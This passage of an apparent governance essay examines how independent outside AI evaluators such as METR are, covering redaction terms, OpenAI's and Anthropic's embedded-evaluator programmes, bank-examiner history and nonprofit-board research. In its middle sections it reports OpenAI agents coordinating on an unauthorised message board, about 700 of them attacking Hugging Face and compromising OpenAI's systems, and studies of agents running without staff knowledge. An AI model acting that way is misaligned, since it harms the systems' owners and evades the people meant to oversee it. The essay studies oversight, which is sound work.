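The best evidence on how this dependence works comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models and has been unusually open about its own compromises. In February and March 2026 it studied whether AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start running inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without the staff's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of private information.

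None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its private information, and those that stayed could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

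Silent withdrawal can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such a study and three have a serious problem. If half of the troubled companies drop out and all the others stay, the published report will cover an average of 8.5 companies, 1.5 of them troubled. Readers will see a rate of about 18% when the true rate is 30%, even if every sentence in the report is accurate. Someone reading about the four companies that finished METR's pilot can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

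METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its decisions. It didn't push back on many redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that wasn't solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out weak claims is good practice if evaluators also leave out weak flattering ones, but METR mentioned doing this only for unflattering claims. Avoiding comparisons seems the bigger loss, because regulators and customers would want to know which of the four companies supervised its agents worst, and publishing that would give the company a strong reason to improve.

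METR stood by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they were wrong. An evaluator who admits that relationships influenced her is more trustworthy than one who says nothing. But readers still can't correct for the influence, because they don't know which sentences it changed.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next large investigation examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They followed METR's standard policy of taking no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

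OpenAI set the period the evaluators could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did, what instructions they had received, how they reasoned and worked together, and whether they tried to hide their actions. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the misconduct was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were.

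Those limits excluded much of what an overseer of OpenAI's management would most want to know. The first warning signs appeared in late May, a month before the period began, and agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after it ended. The investigators could explain the agents' behaviour very well without addressing which executives had known about the danger, and when.

There were defensible reasons for a narrow scope. OpenAI was still investigating, and its staff were busy. METR had accepted in an earlier post, reported by The Decoder, that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. A narrow first investigation is a problem mainly if no full one follows.

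Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working for six days had to get through about 72 records each per day, which allowed about ten minutes per record in a twelve-hour day.

They therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This OpenAI model had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the internal research model behind the other 95% or so, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

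The original plan was even more limited. OpenAI invited the investigators for two days, and they started with about 285 records that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned how the company had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They noted in their second draft that the data were still incomplete. OpenAI then invited them a third time and supplied 1,196 records, some of which they already had. It selected these with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

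Evaluators have some power over a company that wants its report to be believed. If OpenAI had refused, readers would have learned that it had hand-picked the evidence. This power depends on the right to describe the terms of the investigation, which OpenAI had granted at the start. Evaluators who can't disclose what they were refused have much less bargaining power.

OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

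Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had been "consciously aware" that their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This had affected their judgement while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They were concerned about the public's future access to information, and they could have that concern without fearing for their own careers. A trustee who approves a doubtful release to preserve the trust she serves on reasons in much the same way.

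Even so, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. If fear of losing access had controlled the investigation, OpenAI would probably have received a gentler report. The evidence fits a milder effect, in which dependence influences what evaluators agree to study and how they write about it but does not change their main findings.

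### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

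A week later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, so readers can learn that a redaction is disputed even if they can't see what was removed.

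Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers with different terms. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

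A trial period makes sense for people who might reveal a dangerous method by mistake, but it also means that new evaluators have to stay on good terms with the company to earn the freedom to displease it. By the time an evaluator reaches the top tier, she may have spent a year learning which findings cause arguments. An outside body could decide on promotions instead, based on the accuracy of an evaluator's past work and her record of protecting secrets.

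Even a company that lets evaluators write what they like can make their conclusions hard to check. In November, METR published a review that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But he also said "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

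That may well be right, since it would be strange for a safety organisation to publish a guide to building AI faster. McCandlish also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The episode therefore shows that METR can publish an awkward finding about Anthropic, but not what would happen if METR reached a conclusion the company's leaders thought was wrong.

Some outside reviews don't assess the company's decision to withhold evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it summarised but did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Readers who see that an outside expert reviewed the report could easily assume that the review covered this question.

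### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a company's systems and staff, which should help with several of these problems. METR has already tried longer visits. One of its researchers spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

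Under its October agreement, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Employees can talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Unlike METR's case, Accenture's therefore can't show much about an evaluator with no money at stake.

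OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

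Altman promised outsiders "employee level" access in September, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

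That last rule could do a lot of damage, because a worried engineer might speak to an outsider precisely to keep her manager from knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation yet exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that people should welcome the programme and its credible partners, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

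Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But the dismissals could discourage employees from confiding in outside evaluators even if they don't know which account is true.

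| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | One month | Most capable internal models and private information | No approval right, but companies could redact or leave silently |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | Three people for six days | About 1,300 agent records, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
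| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto, with redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI's pilot, from November 2026 | Four organisations | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessment | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |

Both companies choose their evaluators. Since the programmes are voluntary, the companies can presumably also end them, or let an agreement lapse and pick someone else. Evaluators remain employees of their own organisations, so an AI company can't sack them or block their promotion. This protects individual evaluators, but it does less for an organisation whose research depends on access to a handful of companies.

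One safeguard under discussion in October could make this dependence worse. To protect trade secrets, the companies were considering whether to stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An evaluator limited to one company would lose all her access if that company withdrew it, and she would have no other company to compare it with.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They certainly can't read everything, but if each worked there full time for 1,800 hours a year, they would have about 10,800 hours. By the rough figures used earlier for a lone trustee, tracing the important claims for five models would take about 1,000 of those hours. Six people should therefore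 be able to check a company's main safety claims, though they could check much less of what it never wrote down.

Outside evaluators may find it harder to stay detached. The arrangement works best if Anthropic's staff treat them as colleagues, and after a year of shared lunches they may feel like colleagues. Auditors who identify with a client tend to accept its preferred position. Evaluators may identify with the company more strongly if they believe, as most auditors don't, that their client's work could decide the future of humanity.

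### Bank examiners who owned no bank shares

Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of bank regulators, who place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners cannot own shares in the banks they supervise, and they have worked beside bankers for decades, so their record helps show how embedding can affect people.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to examine why its supervision had failed. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and had not pursued problems forcefully enough. He also described a culture at the New York Fed that valued consensus and made people reluctant to disagree with their superiors. One interviewee recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim's interviewees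 were looking back on a disaster, and he had no comparison group of examiners who had worked outside the banks.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

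The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had fired her solely because of her performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit on a point of law, so no court decided which account was true.

Whoever was right about the dismissal, one recording shows that after a meeting about a deal Goldman had disclosed, a Fed employee worried that tough questions might discourage the bank from volunteering such information in future. Wijk and colleagues had the same worry about OpenAI fourteen years later, though METR could only ask for information, while the Fed had legal authority to demand it. Examiners with a right of access evidently still want companies to volunteer information, because they can't demand a document they don't know exists.

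*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) offers some evidence on whether examiners are lenient because they hope for jobs in banking. Many American banks with state charters alternate between federal and state examiners on a schedule fixed by law, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner. This let Agarwal and colleagues compare how the two sets of examiners rated the same bank under the same rules.

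Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. The researchers linked the difference to how much weight each group of examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to the resources each group had. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

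The study covered alternating agencies, so it can't show whether rotating individual examiners prevents them from growing close to a bank. State examiners may also have been right to worry about local borrowers. But the results suggest that overseers can differ greatly in strictness for reasons unrelated to personal gain, and that alternating them makes the difference visible. If METR and another evaluator alternated at Anthropic every year or two, a large change in findings from one to the other would be a reason to look more closely.

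Bank examiners have more power over the companies they assess than AI evaluators do, but their judgements get less public scrutiny. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. However, their ratings of individual banks are confidential, so the public seldom learns when they have been too lenient. METR can publish its judgement of Anthropic under its own name, and other experts can criticise that judgement, but METR can't make Anthropic do anything.

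### What would make an evaluator independent

In a one-page accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six AI companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters noted that the accord doesn't explain how the reviews should work. Anthropic has been more specific, saying that evaluators need expertise, economic and operational independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish.

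Of the five routes to deference, these conditions best address reliance on management for information. Access to training methods and safeguards makes it harder for management to choose what evidence evaluators see, and an expert can notice when a test has failed. Freedom to publish helps address concerns about reputation, because other specialists can see whether the evaluator missed something obvious. Expertise also saves time, though Anthropic's conditions set no minimum number of staff.

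An evaluator can be economically and operationally independent of Anthropic and still face pressure from appointment and social ties. It may owe its place there to Anthropic's choice, and many of its staff may have gone to university with the company's researchers and share their hopes for AI. An open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, comes closer to addressing the problem of appointment by calling for protection from retaliation. It also calls for broad access and for evaluators to control their own findings. To limit financial pressure, it objects to evaluators having other significant business with the company they evaluate.

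Protection from retaliation is difficult to enforce if a company can retaliate by not renewing an evaluator's agreement, because nobody can prove that it would have renewed if the last report had been more favorable. Random assignment of evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, would avoid this problem. It would need a fairly large pool of evaluators, which doesn't exist yet, and a law requiring companies to give them access.

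Until then, companies could agree to fixed terms of two or three years and publish their reasons if they ended one early. They could also agree to disclose when they leave a joint study, without having to reveal confidential information.

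## Is having no financial stake necessary for independence, or enough?

Outside evaluators and bank examiners who own no shares in a company can still worry about losing its cooperation, so a ban on shareholding evidently leaves some pressure to defer. Writers on AI oversight disagree about how much such a ban achieves, partly because they sometimes mean different kinds of independence.

### Three views of what the ban achieves

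Anthropic comes closest to treating the lack of a stake as the core of independence. Investors normally elect a company's directors, who are often paid partly in stock, so directors have good reason to put returns first when safety would cost money. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces designs like Anthropic's to three beliefs: that a company should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors won't do this reliably, and that people who answer to nobody else can represent society instead. On this view, an overseer without shares has no reason to lean towards a launch. When Anthropic called its trustees independent in 2026, it cited only facts about money in support.

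Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, write that accountability balances the trustees' independence. Before appointing a new trustee, the existing ones must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views, though neither can veto the choice. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often.

Other people agree that overseers should have no financial stake but think they also need power, information and secure positions. The evaluators' open letter, for example, objects to other business ties with the company and also asks for broad access and protection from retaliation. Fried and Reiter quote two legal scholars, Levine Schnur and Ofir, who argue that directors appointed to serve the public at companies like OpenAI usually have no shareholders behind them, "rendering their influence largely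 symbolic".

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a practical test of that power. He imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a launch and reserved the computing capacity, while the safety team wants more testing. Sharma recommends that the company specify who can impose a pause, keep enough money to survive one, and set consequences for managers who ignore it. He also suggests that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, because a board is less free to choose a delay if the company can't afford one.

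Anthropic's trustees have some power of this kind. Sharma explains that under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other AI systems already make much of the risk unavoidable, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring outside consent makes sense here because a sincere safety motive can easily lead people to accept that argument, but the requirement will achieve little if the trustees already believe it.

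The remaining view is that independence depends on who controls the overseer and hardly at all on share ownership. Research on co-opted boards lends support to this view, as does Tallarita's warning that Anthropic's founders and employees could combine against the trustees. If overseers serve whoever can replace them, a person management picks will serve management whether or not they own shares. None of these scholars says that shares are irrelevant, but that would follow if control were all that mattered.

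If having no financial stake were enough for independence, we would expect boards whose members own no shares to supervise executives well. If it were necessary, we would expect overseers with large holdings to rarely stand up to executives.

### Fried and Reiter's case for a check by investors

Fried and Reiter raise a separate objection that overseers without a stake may do too much. They call such people self-appointed mission guardians. Investors can't replace the guardians, and nobody can write a bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, so the guardians have neither a boss nor an incentive to pursue the mission well. They may therefore both harm investors and defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

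Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

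Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of market value in the months after the announcement. The dispute can't account for all of that. Unilever warned in the same week that rising costs would squeeze its margins, and six months later investors were also reacting to its failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. The directors' failure to achieve their own aim is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on explaining a share price. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

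OpenAI's 2023 board is Fried and Reiter's other example. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman was reversed, and several of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Their suspicion is reasonable, but nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if the directors had done nothing. The company now has a safety committee that has formally requested delays, and that committee might not exist without the crisis.

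Fried and Reiter favour a "kill switch" that would let a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians. Fried told Gioino that if investors really disliked the guardians' plans, he would expect the guardians to "back off". The switch would make a destructive crusade less likely, but it would also make the guardians defer to people who profit from launches, even though the guardians held no shares. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they don't know whether society would be better off with it.

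They acknowledge that they have only two failures to generalise from. They also set aside Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies, because those bodies' aims mostly agree with investors' interests. People disagree about whether Anthropic is more like Novo Nordisk or Ben & Jerry's. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and profit go together, and if they are right, its trustees should seldom need to do anything investors would hate.

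Since Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic has changed who holds this check on the trustees by requiring every founder's agreement to end the Trust. Sharma adds that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. The company and the founders' holding company can enforce it separately. The trustees therefore answer mainly to the people they are supposed to oversee.

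A guardian could instead answer to a court or a public official. OpenAI's directors already answer partly to two state attorneys general, who gain nothing if the company's valuation rises. Attorneys general have political careers to think about and can't follow every release, but they could act against a board that had plainly abandoned its duty. Fried and Reiter are right that overseers need some check, but it doesn't have to come from investors.

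### Boards on which nobody owns shares

Morley and colleagues compare how Anthropic's trustees choose their successors to how the directors of a non-profit hospital choose theirs. American non-profits are a natural place to test whether having no financial stake is enough for independence, because they have no shareholders and the law forbids them to distribute profits to the people who control them. Thousands of them also file public tax returns that include the chief executive's pay.

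Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, used these returns to study what happens when a non-profit has more savings than it seems to need. Spare money makes executives' lives easier, and a non-profit has no shareholders who can demand it back. They studied 8,727 organisations, mostly large ones, from 1992 to 2001. They estimated a normal endowment for each from its size, field and state, how much its income varied, and whether it could borrow, and counted anything above that as excess.

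They then compared the quarter of organisations with the largest excess to the rest. Chief executives in that quarter earned about 8% more. At the median pay of $215,520 for the head of a health organisation, that would be about $17,000 a year. Organisations in that quarter also devoted a slightly smaller share of their spending to charitable programmes, which for the average organisation would mean 79.5% instead of 81.3%. Of the organisations that entered the top quarter, 62% were still there five years later, compared with 39% in an earlier study of excess cash at ordinary companies.

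Core and colleagues concluded that persistent excess savings were associated with weak control of executives. They considered innocent explanations, such as saving for a new building, but organisations with persistent excess did not go on to expand much faster than others.

A later replication makes that conclusion much less secure. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*, also found that excess endowments were associated with higher pay when they used the original model. When they changed the model to fit the theory better, excess endowments were associated with *lower* pay and a larger share of the budget for programmes. Persistent excess was also associated with growth in buildings and equipment, so some organisations may have been saving for a purpose.

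Even if the original result is right, it is only indirect evidence of deference. Core and colleagues measured pay and spending. They did not observe a board accepting an executive's judgement against the evidence. A board might pay more because the job is harder. Since none of the organisations had shareholders, share ownership can't explain why some did worse than others. The study suggests that some boards of organisations without owners supervise badly, but not that giving directors a stake would have helped.

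*Nonprofit boards* (Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda, 2012) examines a different question, namely how the size of a non-profit's board relates to how it rewards its chief executive. Non-profits with larger boards tied pay less closely to performance, but they also spent more on programmes and had better fundraising. The team's 2006 working paper, *Access, Board Size, and Incentives in Non-Profit Firms*, covers 24,027 organisations from 1998 to 2000. The average board had 15 directors, and each additional programme was associated with about 0.93 more directors, after adjusting for the organisation's size.

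Weak incentives might look like the work of a lenient board, but the working paper explains them differently. In its model, a founder offers board seats to people who bring something useful, such as a network of donors, and each newcomer wants the manager to work on her own favourite project. With N directors and therefore N projects, the best strength of reward for each project is

1 / (c × r × σ² × (N + 1) + 1).

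Here c is how burdensome effort is to the manager, r is how much he dislikes risk, and σ² is how unreliable the measures of his performance are. If c × r × σ² is 0.5, the strength of the reward should be 0.5 with one project and 0.25 with five. The reward weakens because work on one project takes effort from the others. The directors in this model are pressing the manager to do different things, and none of them defers to him.

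The data fit the model, but Aggarwal and colleagues say that cause and effect are almost impossible to establish. For AI overseers, the model's starting point matters more: directors can "use the organization to pursue their own objectives" (*Nonprofit Boards*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011). In *Building a Better Board*, Ruvinksy (2005) describes a survey of 400 New York City non-profits in which members of large boards were more likely to give money, which fits the idea that seats go to people who contribute something.

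An overseer who owns no shares in an AI company may still want other things from it, which could lead her to defer to management. For example, a trustee who joined the oversight body to influence the company's work on jobs or national security might accept a doubtful safety test to win the executives' support for that work. The model doesn't include such bargains, and there is no evidence that any AI company trustee has made one.

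The non-profit research can't settle whether having no financial stake is enough for independence, but one clear counterexample can show that it isn't. Altman was one when he served on OpenAI's safety committee, because he was the company's chief executive and, by his own account, held no stake in it.

### Shareholders who forced out or opposed a chief executive

In June 2017, after months of scandal, investors forced Travis Kalanick to resign as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company. A former engineer had published an account of sexual harassment there, and *The New York Times* had exposed Greyball, software that helped Uber's drivers avoid city inspectors. Five large investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he leave, and he agreed within hours. They couldn't vote him out, because he and his allies held most of the voting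 power.

Benchmark had a partner on Uber's board and owned about 13% of the company, a stake worth roughly $9 billion at Uber's valuation of nearly $70 billion. In August Benchmark also sued Kalanick, accusing him of misleading investors to gain control of extra board seats. It was about as willing to oppose a chief executive as an overseer can be. Benchmark's shares gave it a reason to act and a right to be heard, and Kalanick couldn't dismiss it.

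The investors were independent of management, but they had a financial stake in Uber's success. The scandals threatened the company's value, so removing Kalanick served their financial interest as well as anyone else's. They had backed him through years of fights with regulators while the company grew. Nobody has shown that the investors knew about Greyball, but shareholders have little reason to look for a practice that harms outsiders and helps the business. At an AI company, investors like these might well remove an executive whose recklessness was driving customers away, but they would be less reliable judges of a profitable model that harmed outsiders in ways that were hard to trace.

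Ilya Sutskever is a closer case, because he voted to dismiss Altman despite having a large financial stake in OpenAI's success. He is harder to classify than Benchmark, because he worked under Altman and so was part of the management he opposed.

### Share ownership and dependence on management

The table separates financial stakes from dependence on management. An overseer counts as dependent if she is an executive or if management employs or can replace her.

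| | Dependent on management | Not dependent on management |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a stake** | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and chair of its board in 2023 | Benchmark at Uber in 2017 |
| **Has no stake** | Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety committee until 2024 | OpenAI's three outside directors in 2023 |

Since all four combinations exist, we can't tell whether an overseer depends on management from her lack of shares alone. Many overseers are also only partly independent of management, including Anthropic's trustees, who elect their own successors but serve on a Trust that the founders can help dissolve.

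Management's control over an overseer affects the chance that he will object, but an employee with strong enough reasons can still oppose his boss. Sutskever, for example, belongs beside Brockman in the table, but he voted for the dismissal.

### How an unnecessary and insufficient condition can still help

A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a car crash. Some people survive without one and others die wearing one, but it still makes survival more likely. A ban on shareholding could help in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overseers have these chances of blocking a release that is profitable but too dangerous:

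| | Management can replace her | Management cannot replace her |
|---|---|---|
| Has shares | 10% | 40% |
| Has no shares | 20% | 60% |

Taking away her shares raises the chance of a block in both columns, but some people with shares would still block the release, and many without shares would not. With these numbers, secure tenure raises the chance more than the ban on shares does. Doing both raises it most, from 10% to 60%.

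A company could also weaken its oversight while removing a financial interest. If it replaced an investor's representative whom management couldn't dismiss with a trustee who owned no shares but could be dismissed by management, the chance of a block would fall from 40% to 20%, even though the company could truthfully announce that its overseer no longer had any money at stake.

The benefit of the ban on financial stakes also depends on what management wants. An overseer who owns shares has a reason to favour a profitable launch, but also a reason to object to a wasteful merger. The ban therefore suits a safety committee better than a board that has to supervise everything the executives do.

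Having no financial stake is almost by definition necessary for independence from a company's commercial success, since a shareholder gains when the company's value rises. A trivial holding makes no practical difference, so it doesn't matter that the Trust's own shares carry a very small financial claim. But having no stake isn't enough. An overseer may have other business ties to the company, as Adam D'Angelo did in 2023, or may want its revenue to grow because she believes that revenue pays for the safest research.

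Having no financial stake is neither necessary for independence from management, as Benchmark showed, nor enough, as Altman's place on the safety committee showed. It probably still makes an overseer more likely to act independently when executives want to release something profitable and dangerous, because it removes one interest the overseer would otherwise share with them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. That would require comparing overseers with and without shares who had the same powers, information and security of tenure, and too few AI companies have such overseers to make the comparison.
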